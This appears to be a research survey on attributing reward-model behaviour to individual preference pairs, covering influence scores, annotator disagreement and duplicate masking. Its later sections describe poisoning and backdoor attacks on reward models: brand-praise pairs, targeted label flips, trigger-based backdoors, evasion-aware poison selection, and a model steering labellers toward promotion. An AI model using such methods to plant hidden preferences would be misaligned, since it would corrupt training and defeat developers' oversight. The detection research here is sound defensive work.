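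A simpler explanation is that training on helpful pairs alone makes the model too confident. In the ten-comparison example, suppose 90 per cent of target labels favour the feature. Pairs that favour it are then helpful, and training only on them raises the weight from its starting value of 1.386. The target loss falls from 0.362 to 0.325 as the weight reaches 2.197, then rises to 0.418 at a weight of 4. The average target margin grows throughout, from 1.1 to 3.2. With Zhang and colleagues' most helpful third, the loss also fell and then rose while the average margin kept growing. An influence score predicts the effect of a small change, so it cannot show whether thousands of steps on similar pairs will help. This overfitting can happen even if every training and target label is correct.

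The full experiments used five models with up to eight billion parameters and replaced the influence scores with scores from forward passes, which take less compute. Training on the selected 50 to 64 per cent of the data raised the average win rate by 13.58 per cent relative to training on all of it. For Llama-3.1-8B with DPO, the gain was about 9 percentage points. A random selection of the same size did slightly worse than the full dataset, so using less data does not explain the improvement. In many cases, the method still beat full-data training after the researchers flipped 10 to 40 per cent of the labels in the target set.

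### From DPO to a separate reward model

No known study has kept only the middle of the ranking to train a separate reward model. The Bradley-Terry loss could make a reward model overconfident in the same way, but this might matter less. In the example above, the reward model ranks responses in the same order at a weight of 4 as at 2.197, so its accuracy is the same even though its loss is higher. The larger margins could still affect a language model trained on the rewards.

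The closest evidence from a reward model seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' DPO result. When Fein and Aranguiz-Dias removed the 30 per cent of pairs with the most helpful gradient dot products, accuracy fell to chance. However, they removed only one end of the ranking, while Zhang and colleagues' rule removes both. Because the scores add up to roughly zero, removing only the helpful pairs lets the harmful ones dominate training, while removing both ends largely preserves the balance. The DPO result therefore doesn't justify discarding the most helpful pairs and keeping the most harmful ones.

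### Error or difference of opinion?

People often disagree about which response is better, and most of this disagreement does not seem to come from carelessness. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets with several labels per pair. Annotators preferred different responses in 39 per cent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2, leaving out pairs on which all the preferences were slight. The researchers then examined samples of these pairs to identify the causes of disagreement, and a pair could have more than one cause.

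| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |

Errors in a response can lead to wrong labels, because one annotator may miss a mistake that another notices. But the most common cause in both datasets was the amount of detail, which makes length bias harder to identify. A pair that harms a target set of short answers would have the same influence score whether the annotator assumed that longer was better or wanted the extra detail.

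Some dissenting labels don't reflect a settled opinion, though. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test in which ten people judged the same responses again after three days. They preferred the same response in 73.9 per cent of the cases they had first called "much better" and 58.6 per cent of those they had called "slightly better". Some of the disagreement between people may therefore arise because each person's own answers vary.

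*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes genuine preferences from answers given without any opinion, preferences that people make up on the spot, and artefacts of the question. Repeating a question after some time, rewording it or changing the order of the responses can help tell these apart. But consistent answers are not always enough, because two annotators can each answer consistently and still disagree if they are judging different things. For example, one may take "helpful" to mean informative and the other may take it to mean emotionally supportive.

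In the data Ghafouri and colleagues examined, leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority judgement about harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Removing annotators at random would also reverse some close votes, so inconsistency may not explain the whole figure.

### Pruning and minority views

Deleting harmful pairs could remove a minority's opinions along with the mistakes. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suggest that harmful examples "go against the consensus found in the training data", which could describe either a minority opinion or an error. Some methods are designed to favour the consensus. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025), a study of DPO for image generators, acknowledges that minority preferences include both mistakes and differences in taste, but aims to correct their influence towards the general public's view. An improvement after pruning doesn't show that the deleted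 labels were wrong, either. Yeh and Li got the best results from two cleaning methods by removing 20 to 30 per cent of the pairs, which they note matches the known level of noise in HH-RLHF. But noise estimates based on disagreement would also count minority opinions.

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) compares the preferences of people in seven countries, including Chile, Israel and South Africa, with the scores of a general reward model. The scores contradicted the local label on a third to a half of the pairs. A cleaning method that used this model to identify wrong labels would delete all of these local preferences.

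The researchers treated these pairs as the distinctive part of each country's preferences. A reward model trained on all of a country's pairs got 62.1 per cent of that country's test pairs right on average, but only 27.4 per cent of the distinctive ones. Training on the distinctive pairs alone raised accuracy on distinctive test pairs to 63.0 per cent but lowered overall accuracy to 46.9 per cent. The best compromise also used only the distinctive pairs, but gave less weight to those whose labels differed most from the general model's predictions. It scored 62.7 per cent overall and 40.6 per cent on distinctive pairs. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that some of these labels may be annotation errors. Giving them less weight also reduces the influence of any minority opinions that differ most from the mainstream.

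The study did not use influence functions, which have the advantage of letting a developer choose a target set that represents the minority. As the 70 per cent row of the first table shows, if 30 per cent of people dislike a feature but only 20 per cent of the training labels oppose it, a representative target set makes the opposing pairs helpful.

A developer could also build one target set per group. Influence is linear in the target gradient, so a pair's score on a combined set is the weighted average

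$$s_i=\sum_k p_k\,s_{i,k},$$

where $p_k$ is group $k$'s share of the set and $s_{i,k}$ is the pair's score on that group's labels. The average can hide a conflict. If a pair scores +0.2 with a group that makes up 90 per cent of the set and −1 with the other 10 per cent, its combined score is +0.08. It would count as harmful even though it helps the minority far more than it harms the majority. With separate scores, the developer could check pairs that harm every group for errors and treat pairs that help some groups and harm others as possible differences of opinion.

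This requires knowing who gave each label. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) selects representative panels of raters using the demographic details in PRISM, the dataset that Oh and colleagues used, but notes that public preference datasets rarely include such details. Some datasets also leave out much of the disagreement between annotators. The public version of HelpSteer2, for example, excludes the samples on which they disagreed most.

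A single reward cannot represent two opposing preferences, even if the target set is representative. If 70 per cent of people prefer one response and 30 per cent prefer the other, the minority makes the margin smaller but does not change which response scores higher. In practice, the margin may not shrink at all. *Diverging Preferences* found that ordinary reward models favoured one response about as strongly on contested pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed, even after training on every annotator's label. Training models to predict a distribution of rewards for each response instead improved the AUC for identifying contested pairs by 0.16.

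## What happens to the scores when pairs are duplicated?

Each copy of a duplicated pair usually gets a lower influence score than the pair would get on its own, even if the copies together determine which response the reward model scores higher. Removing one copy changes little because the others still train the model towards the same preference. This effect, which statisticians call masking, can hide wrong labels, since a mislabeled pair that appears five times may rank below a less harmful one that appears once.

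### One copy, two copies and ten copies

Suppose only one training pair has responses that differ in a certain feature, and the labeller chose the response with that feature. That pair's margin is the feature's weight $w$, and a penalty of $0.05w^2$ keeps the weight finite. The loss $-\log\sigma(w)+0.05w^2$ is lowest at a weight of about 1.63. Removing the pair leaves only the penalty, so the weight falls to 0.

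With two identical copies, the weight is about 2.13. Removing one copy lowers it by about 0.5, to 1.63, because the other copy remains. Removing both lowers it by 2.13. The table compares the actual decreases with the influence function's estimates. The estimate for removing all the copies is the sum of the estimates for removing each one.

| Identical copies | Weight | True fall, removing one | Estimated fall, removing one | True fall, removing all | Estimated fall, removing all |
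|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.63 | 1.63 | 0.69 | 1.63 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 2.13 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 2.13 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 3.36 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 3.36 | 0.79 |

Adding a second copy of a preference pair roughly halves the influence estimate for each copy. The second copy increases the margin, which makes the label less surprising, and adds curvature to the loss, which makes the weight harder to move. The total estimate therefore barely changes as copies are added, while the true effect of removing them all doubles.

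More accurate scores for single pairs would not solve this. With two copies, the exact effects of removing each one add up to 0.99, less than half the effect of removing both. With ten copies, the estimate for one copy is almost exact, but the estimates add up to only a quarter of the group's effect. A method can therefore match leave-one-out retraining closely and still underestimate the group's effect. As *Integrated Influence* (2025) explains, leaving out one example removes only the information unique to it and keeps what it shares with the rest of the data.

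Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, derived the exact relationship for linear regression. If each of $c$ identical copies has leverage $h$, removing all of them has

$$\frac{c(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times the effect of removing one. This ratio is always greater than $c$. For two copies, it is 2.25 at a leverage of 0.1 and 6 at a leverage of 0.4. Masking is therefore worst when the copies are almost the only data in their direction.

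Examples that are similar but not identical can also mask each other's influence. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, fitted a line to 1,000 ordinary points and a cluster of ten distant ones. The slope was 0.52 with all the points and −0.99 without the cluster. Removing the ten points with the largest individual effects eliminated only part of the cluster, and the slope stayed positive. Removing one point at a time and refitting found all ten, because each removal made the influence of the others easier to detect. For a large reward model, each refit would require another training run.

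### Paraphrases, rankings and contradictory labels

Whether two pairs mask each other depends on $v_i$, the direction in which pair $i$ moves the parameters. Exact copies have the same $v_i$, and paraphrases of the same comparison probably have similar ones, so paraphrases should mask each other almost as strongly as exact copies do.

Masking can also happen when no pair repeats. If a labeller ranks response A above B and B above C, developers can turn the ranking into the pairs A–B, B–C and A–C. The A–C margin is always the sum of the A–B and B–C margins, so the A–C pair adds little. Suppose the reward model has one weight for the gap between A and B and another for the gap between B and C, each with the same penalty as before. Training on all three pairs gives A a margin of 3.52 over C, and removing the A–C pair lowers it only to 3.27.

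Copies with contradictory labels have the opposite effect. If one copy favours the feature and the other opposes it, the weight is 0. Removing either copy moves the weight by 1.63, but removing both leaves it at 0. The influence function estimates a change of 0.83 for each copy, in opposite directions, so the estimates correctly sum to 0. Contradictory copies are therefore easier to notice than matching ones, though it is impossible to tell from the scores which label is right.

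### Removing duplicates before training

Developers can avoid much of the problem by removing duplicates first. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of reward models, discards a pair if its conversation, chosen response and rejected response all match those of another pair. This catches exact copies that appear in several public datasets. It misses paraphrases and contradictory copies, in which the chosen and rejected responses are swapped.

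*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, uses a looser test on its prompts. Its pipeline first checks for exact matches, ignoring capital letters, spaces and punctuation. It then converts each prompt into a vector with an embedding model, groups prompts with a cosine similarity of at least 0.70, and keeps one from each group. This suits a benchmark that needs varied prompts. In training data, the same rule could discard pairs that share a prompt but compare different responses, even though those pairs may teach different preferences.

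Repeated judgements of the same two responses can also be useful evidence. Suppose the ten comparisons worked by hand came from ten people judging the same pair, and eight chose the response with the feature. Keeping one copy of each label would leave one vote on each side, and the weight would fall from 1.386 to 0. Storing the pair once with a count for each label would be better, since this leaves the training loss unchanged and lets someone score all the votes together.

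No known study reports how common duplicates are within public preference datasets. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) found that 3.04 per cent of examples in C4, a web page dataset, and 13.63 per cent in RealNews, a news article dataset, were near-duplicates. In preference datasets, people or models write responses to chosen prompts, so the rates could be much higher or lower.

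In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) started with 77,004 usable pairs from the Skywork preference dataset. They removed every pair whose prompt matched a benchmark prompt or that shared 13 consecutive words with the benchmarks. This removed 13 per cent of the pairs, leaving 66,850. Some of the removed pairs may have shared only a stock phrase with the benchmarks, and paraphrased test questions could have passed the filter.

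Overlap with the target set distorts influence scores as well as accuracy. If a training pair also appears in the target set with the same label, the two have the same $v_i$, so the training pair always counts as helpful to its copy under the formula. A wrong label that appears in both places would therefore look helpful. Developers who take both sets from the same dataset should check for copies before computing scores.

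### Scoring a cluster as a group

A developer can keep similar pairs in the data and estimate the effect of removing the whole cluster. The calculation uses the Hessian of the remaining data, as in Rubinstein and Hopkins's correction for a single example. For $c$ identical copies, each with leverage $h$, this means dividing the sum of their estimates by $1-ch$. In the two-copy example, $h$ is 0.328, so the estimate rises from 0.73 to 2.13. This is exact because only the penalty remains once both copies are removed, and its curvature is constant. In a real reward model, the curvature of the remaining data would also change, so the result would be approximate.

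Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a different correction, which accounts for the curvature of the target loss. For every two members $a$ and $b$ of the group, they calculate an interaction. With a linear reward, it is

$$\kappa(a,b)=\big(1-\sigma(\Delta_a)\big)\big(1-\sigma(\Delta_b)\big)\,v_a^\top H^{-1}H_tH^{-1}v_b,$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the target loss. The estimated effect of removing the group is the usual sum plus half the total of these interactions, including each member's interaction with itself. With a Bradley-Terry target loss, the interaction is never negative for copies with the same label and never positive for copies with opposite labels.

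The team tested six combinations of dataset and model, with models ranging from logistic regression to a small image network but no reward models. For each, they removed groups of similar training examples and retrained from scratch to measure the true effects. Their correction improved the rank correlation between estimated and true effects in every case, by up to 0.67.

The correction can leave most of the masking in place, because it still uses the first-order estimate of how far the parameters move. Suppose the target in the two-copy example is another pair that favours the feature. Removing both copies raises that target's loss by 0.581. The ordinary sum predicts 0.078, and adding the interactions increases this only to 0.104. If the measured behaviour is the margin of a linear reward, $H_t$ is zero and the correction has no effect. The correction may therefore be more useful for ranking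 groups than for predicting how much a reward model would change.

When choosing data to add, summing the scores leads to the opposite error, overstating the benefit of adding both copies. Adding the first copy raises the weight by 1.63, but adding the second raises it by only another 0.49. Heo and colleagues tested this by selecting 5 per cent of about 270,000 instruction examples to train Llama-3.1-8B. Selection by ordinary influence scores gave an average of 57.3 on seven tasks, worse than the 63.0 from random selection. Penalising examples that resembled those already selected raised the average to 66.9.

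### Shapley values

Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, divide the effect of a whole dataset among its members. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied them to training data. For a dataset $D$ of $n$ pairs, the value of pair $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\Big[m\big(\theta(S\cup\{i\})\big)-m\big(\theta(S)\big)\Big],$$

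where $\theta(S)$ is the model trained on subset $S$ and $m$ is the measured behaviour. This is the average change that the pair makes when someone adds all the pairs to an empty dataset in a random order.

In the two-copy example, whichever copy comes first raises the weight by 1.63, and the other raises it by 0.49. Each copy comes first half the time, so each has a Shapley value of 1.06. The two values add up to the full 2.13, unlike the leave-one-out effects, which add up to 0.99.

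In *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification*, Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues (2026) duplicated every training point for a classifier that labels each point by a vote among its nearest neighbours. All the leave-one-out values became zero, but most of the non-zero Shapley values stayed non-zero, as did most of the Banzhaf values, which give every subset equal weight.

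Giving identical pairs equal credit helps explain a model's behaviour, but it creates a problem if developers pay for data based on that credit. Suppose two labellers each submit the same pair and receive credit of 1.06. If one of them submits it again, the three copies produce a weight of 2.43 and receive 0.81 each. The labeller who submitted twice now has 1.62, and the other has lost about a quarter of their credit. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that a contributor's total Shapley value rises with the number of copies. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) argues that creators should receive the value of the original data, and that anyone who repackages it should receive only the value of what they add.

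An exact answer is also hard to compute, because it requires training a model on every subset of the pairs. Sampling random orders reduces the number of models but still takes many training runs. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) avoids retraining by adding up each example's contribution at every step of a single run. This measures contributions to that one model, so it does not estimate what would have happened without the other copies.

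In *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2026) calculated Shapley values for whole sources of preference data instead of single pairs. They divided UltraFeedback into nine sources and trained language models with IPO, a method similar to DPO. An exact calculation would normally need 511 trained models, but they trained one model per source and added up how much each source changed the log-probability of a response. The errors were at most twice the normal variation between training runs.

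This shortcut treats duplicates differently from ordinary training. It assumes that the model is trained on one source after another, with each stage starting from the previous model. A second, identical source would then shift the log-probabilities as much as the first, doubling the total shift. But with ideal optimisation, training once on the pooled copies would give the same result as training on one copy. No known study has used retraining to calculate Shapley values for individual pairs in a reward model.

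### Using influence to find duplicates

Masking leaves a pattern in the scores that can reveal duplicates. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, tested this on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. Their data contained 1,000 unique questions with answers and another 100 that each appeared in five nearly identical versions. They trained 1,000 models, each on a random half of the data, and measured how much including each record lowered the loss on itself and on every other record.

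Including a unique record lowered its own loss by 1.41 on average, compared with 0.50 for a record with near-duplicates. The ratio of the largest influence on a record to the second largest separated the two groups more clearly. It averaged 9.1 for unique records and 1.3 for records with near-duplicates, because a near-duplicate influenced the record almost as much as the record influenced itself. After excluding CIFAR-10 images with little influence on themselves, the researchers examined the six with the lowest ratios and found a near-duplicate of each. They did not measure how many duplicates the ratio missed. *Datamodels* (2022) had earlier used a related method to find test images with near-copies in the training data.

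No known study has tested whether attribution methods can find duplicate preference pairs. Comparing the compressed gradients that Min and colleagues already store for each pair would test this with little computation. The gradient of a pair's loss is $v_i$ multiplied by a negative number, so before compression the cosine similarity is 1 for two exact copies and −1 for copies with opposite labels, whatever their margins. Paraphrases should have similarities close to 1 or −1. Unlike comparing prompts, this would distinguish pairs that repeat a preference from pairs that contradict it.

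## Can the methods find pairs inserted on purpose?

Influence scores can help a developer find poisoned pairs if the developer has already seen their effect on the reward model and can build a target set from it. There is little evidence that the scores can find pairs whose purpose is unknown. No known study has hidden an attacker's pairs in a reward model's training data and then searched for them with influence scores. The closest tests used fine-tuned language models, and the rankings were usually only moderately better than chance.

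### How few pairs have been enough

Attackers can change what a reward model prefers by altering a few per cent of its data or less. In an early demonstration, *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added pairs meant to make a language model praise or criticise a chosen subject, such as Coca-Cola or Shell. They added 2,000 pairs to 44,000 from HH-RLHF, and 3,500 pairs to 349,000 from SHP, which is based on Reddit votes. A three-billion-parameter reward model trained on the clean HH-RLHF data scored answers that served the attack above the answers people had originally preferred 22 per cent of the time, and poisoning raised this to 88 per cent. On SHP, the figure rose from 65 to 90 per cent.

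Accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at about 72 per cent on HH-RLHF and 73 per cent on SHP, so a standard evaluation would not have revealed the attack. The team also used the reward models to train language models. In 18 of 24 combinations of subject, sentiment and dataset, the share of answers that mentioned the subject with the intended slant grew to at least a tenth. In ten of the twelve combinations where the intended slant was praise, almost every final answer praised the subject. The reward models were not the only cause, because the team had also fine-tuned the language models on some of the poisoned answers.

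Flipping existing labels can take even fewer changes. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (2024), in which flipping 0.3 per cent of the labels was enough, and an attack on DPO that needed 0.5 per cent. For their own experiments, Shi, Xie and colleagues trained reward models on about 102,000 pairs, mostly about safety. The table gives their three-billion-parameter model's scores on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench, a standard benchmark. "Safety features" are patterns in the reward model's internal representations that distinguish safe answers from unsafe ones.

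| How the researchers chose the labels to flip | Safety, 0.5% flipped | Safety, 5% flipped | Chat, 0.5% flipped | Chat, 5% flipped |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| At random | 94.7 | 93.9 | 90.2 | 84.6 |
| By reward margin | 93.2 | 81.1 | 86.6 | 54.5 |
| By safety features | 86.9 | 75.1 | 90.8 | 90.5 |

Without any flips, the model scored 94.9 on safety and 89.1 on chat. About 510 chosen flips lowered its safety score by 8 points and a one-billion-parameter model's by 9, while the same number of random flips had almost no effect. Flips chosen by margin would be easier to notice, because at higher rates they sharply lowered the chat score too.

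Damage to a single topic can also have little effect on overall accuracy. Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, flipped a quarter of the pairs about hate speech before training two small reward models. Overall accuracy fell by 2.1 points in one and 1.0 point in the other. Flipping every pair on the topic lowered it by only 6.7 and 3.3 points.

A model can learn the poisoned pairs without adopting the behaviour widely. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a DPO experiment in which 10 per cent of the pairs favoured a negative attitude towards AI. After training, both language models preferred the attacker's response in nearly all the poisoned pairs. On new prompts, however, the attack succeeded only 30 per cent of the time with one model and 7 per cent with the other.

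### Does a larger dataset protect the reward model?

The number of poisoned samples may be a better measure of these attacks than their percentage of the dataset. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. The number of poisoned documents an attack needed stayed almost constant as the models and datasets grew. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. No known study has tested whether this pattern holds for preference pairs.

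The number of flipped pairs needed to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, could plausibly stay the same as the dataset grows. Clean pairs rarely contain the trigger, so adding more of them does little to oppose the backdoor. The minimum number of flips grows with the dataset only when the rest of the data consistently oppose the attacker's aim. For example, many clean pairs would oppose an attacker who wanted the reward model to favour dangerous answers to ordinary requests.

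*Best-of-Venom* suggests that the number of planted pairs an attack needs may grow more slowly than the dataset. SHP was nearly eight times as large as the HH-RLHF data, but the attack used only 1.75 times as many pairs and produced a similar preference for the attacker's answers. This is weak evidence, because the clean SHP model already favoured those answers much more often than the clean HH-RLHF model did. A proper test would be to plant the same pairs in subsets of different sizes from one dataset and train a reward model on each.

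### Why poisoned pairs are harder to find than mistakes

A poisoned pair can have a reasonable label. On SHP, the clean reward model agreed with the attacker's label on 80 per cent of test pairs of the most common poisoned type, compared with 73 per cent of ordinary test pairs. It agreed much less often on the two rarer types, so its agreement across all poisoned pairs was about 60 per cent. A developer who flagged every label that a clean model disagreed with would therefore catch about 40 per cent of the poisoned pairs, but also 27 per cent of the ordinary ones. Because ordinary pairs are far more numerous, fewer than 2 per cent of the flagged pairs would be poisoned. On HH-RLHF, where poisoned pairs made up a larger share of the data, about 7 per cent of the flagged pairs would be poisoned. Baumgärtner and colleagues conclude that such pairs are difficult to detect because the answers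 closely resemble the originals in wording and meaning. A search for odd text would miss them, but an influence score might not, because it depends on how training on the pair changes the model.

An influence score reveals a pair's effect only on behaviour that the target set contains. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) discusses backdoored reward models that reverse their preferences when a trigger appears and otherwise behave normally. Suppose a linear reward model has one feature for the trigger's effect, unrelated to all its other features. If the responses in a poisoned pair differ only in this feature, the pair's influence score on a target pair without it is zero, because $v_t^\top H^{-1}v_i$ is zero. The score would be zero even if the poisoned pair badly damaged the model's preferences on prompts with the trigger.

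The target set may also lack a whole type of task. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), a study of models trained on instructions and answers, considers attackers who place their examples in tasks that the clean data do not cover. A target set taken from the clean data would then contain no examples of those tasks.

Mistakes by careless labellers tend to conflict with one another, but an attacker's pairs can all train the model toward the same preference, so they can mask each other as copies of a pair do. In the DPO experiment, the models had learned nearly all the poisoned preferences by the end of training, so few of their labels still contradicted the models' rankings. Scores from earlier checkpoints, as in TracIn, might reveal more.

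Poisoned pairs are also rarer than mistakes, so false alarms are a bigger problem. Suppose 150 of 15,000 pairs are poisoned. In the two-normal illustration used for mislabelled pairs, a detector with an AUC of 0.80 must flag about 1,800 pairs to catch half of the poisoned ones, and only 4 per cent of the flagged pairs are poisoned. With an AUC of 0.66, it must flag about 4,200, of which fewer than 2 per cent are poisoned. The AUC would have to be about 0.97 for half the flagged pairs to be poisoned.

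### Tracing back from a bad judgement

Poisoned pairs are much easier to find once someone has seen the reward model make a mistake. Suppose a developer notices that it scores an answer praising a soft drink above a more accurate answer. If poisoned pairs caused this, they all push the margin between the two scores in the same direction, so ranking pairs by their influence on that margin should place some of the poisoned ones near the top. The developer may be able to spot what they share by reading a few of the top pairs, and could then search the text for the brand name to find the rest, including those with low influence scores.

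The developer could test whether the suspected pairs caused the judgement by retraining without them. If the retrained reward model still favours the soft drink, the bias may come from the original language model, or the developer may have missed enough poisoned pairs to preserve it.

### Scanning without a suspect

A developer who has no bad judgement to start from could build target sets for many imagined attacks. Writing the sets would take far more work than the computation. At the speed that Min and colleagues reported, computing the gradients for a thousand sets of 50 pairs would take less than six hours, plus a short scoring step for each set. The method would still miss an attack on a subject that nobody had imagined. Some pairs in clean data would also score as harmful for every target set, so the developer would need to know what a normal ranking looks like.

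Another approach is to identify the concepts that the labels reward and let people judge whether they should be rewarded. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, do this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal representations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. They test which features differ significantly between chosen and rejected responses, then show the corresponding concepts to a user. Using this method on Dolci, a public preference dataset, they found that training on the data made a language model easier to manipulate into unsafe answers. Users don't need to suspect a particular problem beforehand, but the method identifies concepts instead of ranking pairs by their effect.

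How well such a search works should depend on how common the planted feature is in clean data. Suppose the feature distinguishes the responses in 10,000 clean pairs and is equally likely to be in the chosen or the rejected response. The difference between the chosen and rejected counts then has a standard deviation of 100. Adding 150 poisoned pairs shifts it by only 1.5 standard deviations, which would not stand out among thousands of features. If the feature distinguishes the responses in only 100 clean pairs, the standard deviation is 10 and the shift is 15 standard deviations. Planted praise for an obscure company should therefore be easier to detect than a small increase in flattery.

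Bhalla and colleagues also planted traits such as overconfidence and conflict avoidance in 5 per cent of the data used for fine-tuning and DPO. Several changes to training suppressed the traits in an eight-billion-parameter language model, though filtering out individual tokens was less reliable for traits that affected a whole answer. The team knew each trait in advance and used separate examples to identify it, so the experiment did not test whether they could discover a hidden trait.

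### What tests on planted data found

Min and colleagues ran the closest direct test on a reward model so far, searching for planted labels that favoured long or flattering answers. The labels imitated biased labellers rather than an attacker, and the team knew which bias to look for.

Influence functions also have more difficulty tracing several separate attacks than one, even when the search starts from known harmful behaviour. Li and colleagues fine-tuned large language models on instructions that included backdoors, then used influence scores to trace the harmful behaviour back to the poisoned examples. The scores worked well when all the examples used one trigger, but their accuracy fell sharply as the number of different triggers grew. Comparing the models' internal representations of the examples remained fairly accurate.

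*PRISM*, the method that defines its target with pairs of responses, examines tracing back in more detail. The researchers fine-tuned three language models on data in which 1 to 50 per cent of the examples contained insecure code, wrong mathematics or wrong medical advice. This made the models less honest on a benchmark. For every question on which a model had become less honest, the researchers paired its answers from before and after fine-tuning, then ranked the training examples by their influence on the model's preference for the dishonest answer.

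Across 20 combinations of model, type of error and share of harmful data, the AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.79 and averaged 0.66. Removing the top-ranked examples and retraining lowered the average dishonesty rate from 57.2 to 53.1 per cent, while removing the same number at random lowered it to 56.9 per cent. These figures come from one training run per setting. The researchers warn that if the target examples leave out part of the behaviour, the ranking may favour only the part they include.

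LESS, an existing influence method that does not weight the target examples by the model's preference, did worse than guessing in all 20 settings. Its AUC averaged 0.31 and fell as low as 0.12. Values this low mean that it separated the two groups but ranked them in the wrong order. Reversing its rankings would have given an average of 0.69, slightly better than PRISM, but a developer with no known poisoned examples could not have told that they needed reversing.

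The researchers also had a language model judge whether each example was harmful. Its AUC averaged 0.63 but varied widely by type of error. It was 0.98 in one of the medical settings and close to 0.5 on the wrong mathematics. Reading the content works well when the judge can recognise the harm, and a stronger judge would probably recognise more of it.

### A result that failed on new groups

In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) tried to find poisoned examples in a mixture of 6,849 bad medical answers and the same number of ordinary chat examples. Fine-tuning on this mixture made a 14-billion-parameter language model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. For each group of 685 examples, Epifano retrained the model without it and measured how much less likely the model was to produce 71 of those harmful answers. The table gives the rank correlation between this change and each method's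 total score for the group. Epifano used the first ten groups to choose and tune the methods, then tested them on 20 new random groups.

| Score for each example | Ten tuning groups | 20 new groups |
|---|---:|---:|
| Influence with damping | 0.87 | −0.05 |
| EK-FAC | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Bayesian influence | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Content judge | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| True labels (poisoned or not) | 0.15 | 0.04 |

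The high correlations on the tuning groups did not recur on the new groups. Six of the tuning groups were taken from different parts of an earlier gradient-based ranking, so they differed in ways that suited gradient methods. On the new groups, 95 per cent of random scores would have had a correlation between −0.44 and 0.44, and every method's correlation was within that range.

Influence scores may still be able to find poisoned examples despite this failure, because even the true labels had a correlation of only 0.04. A random group of 685 examples contains about 343 poisoned ones, with a standard deviation of about 13, so the number of poisoned examples varied too little to explain much of the difference between groups. Retraining also added noise, and 67 of the 71 harmful answers responded to the same question. A better test would have used groups with very different numbers of poisoned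 examples and a wider range of harmful answers.

Epifano counted the poisoned examples among the 685 ranked highest by influence and found 526 (77 per cent), compared with half expected by chance. Of the 685 examples that a language model judged most harmful, 684 were poisoned. Scoring the data with all the attribution methods took 11.7 hours on an H100 processor, while the judge cost a few dollars. For openly harmful content, having a language model read the examples was cheaper and more accurate. The judge might lose this advantage in an attack like Best-of-Venom, because a preference pair in which the better answer happens to praise a brand is much harder to recognise than bad medical advice.

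### Attackers who choose their data carefully

SAFER is the only one of these projects to include both deliberate poisoning and a cleaning method for reward models, but the researchers tested the two separately. They scored each pair by how much more strongly its chosen response activated safety features than its rejected response. To clean the original data, they deleted the pairs with the lowest scores. Deleting 4 per cent raised the smaller model's safety score from 92.3 to 94.2 and the larger model's from 94.9 to 96.5. Some of this gain could be chance, since random deletion gave the smaller model scores between 91.2 and 93.0.

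Shi and colleagues used the same scores to choose which labels to flip in their poisoning experiment. Flipping a label reverses the sign of the pair's score, so the flipped pairs would probably have fallen to the bottom of the ranking, where the cleaning method would delete them. Such a test would be too easy because the attacker and the defender would be using the same score, and it would show little about attacks designed in other ways.

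Choosing poisoned examples at random can make a test too easy as well. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) compared different sets of poisoned examples for fine-tuning eight-billion-parameter language models. The attack's success rate ranged from 3 to 80 per cent depending on which examples the researchers chose, with the trigger, the intended behaviour and the number of examples held fixed. Their selection method beat the best influence-based method by 30 percentage points on average. Attackers can therefore use attribution methods too, and an attacker who chooses examples carefully may need to hide far fewer than one who picks them at random. No known study has tested influence-based detection in a reward model against an attacker who tries to avoid it.

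### When every label is correct

A reward model can learn an unwanted preference even if nobody inserts a pair or mislabels one. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) describes how this can happen when the language model in training writes the responses that people compare. If the model's better answers also tend to promote a brand or a political view, labellers who care only about quality will keep choosing them. The labels record which answer was better but not why, so the reward model may learn to value the promotion as well.

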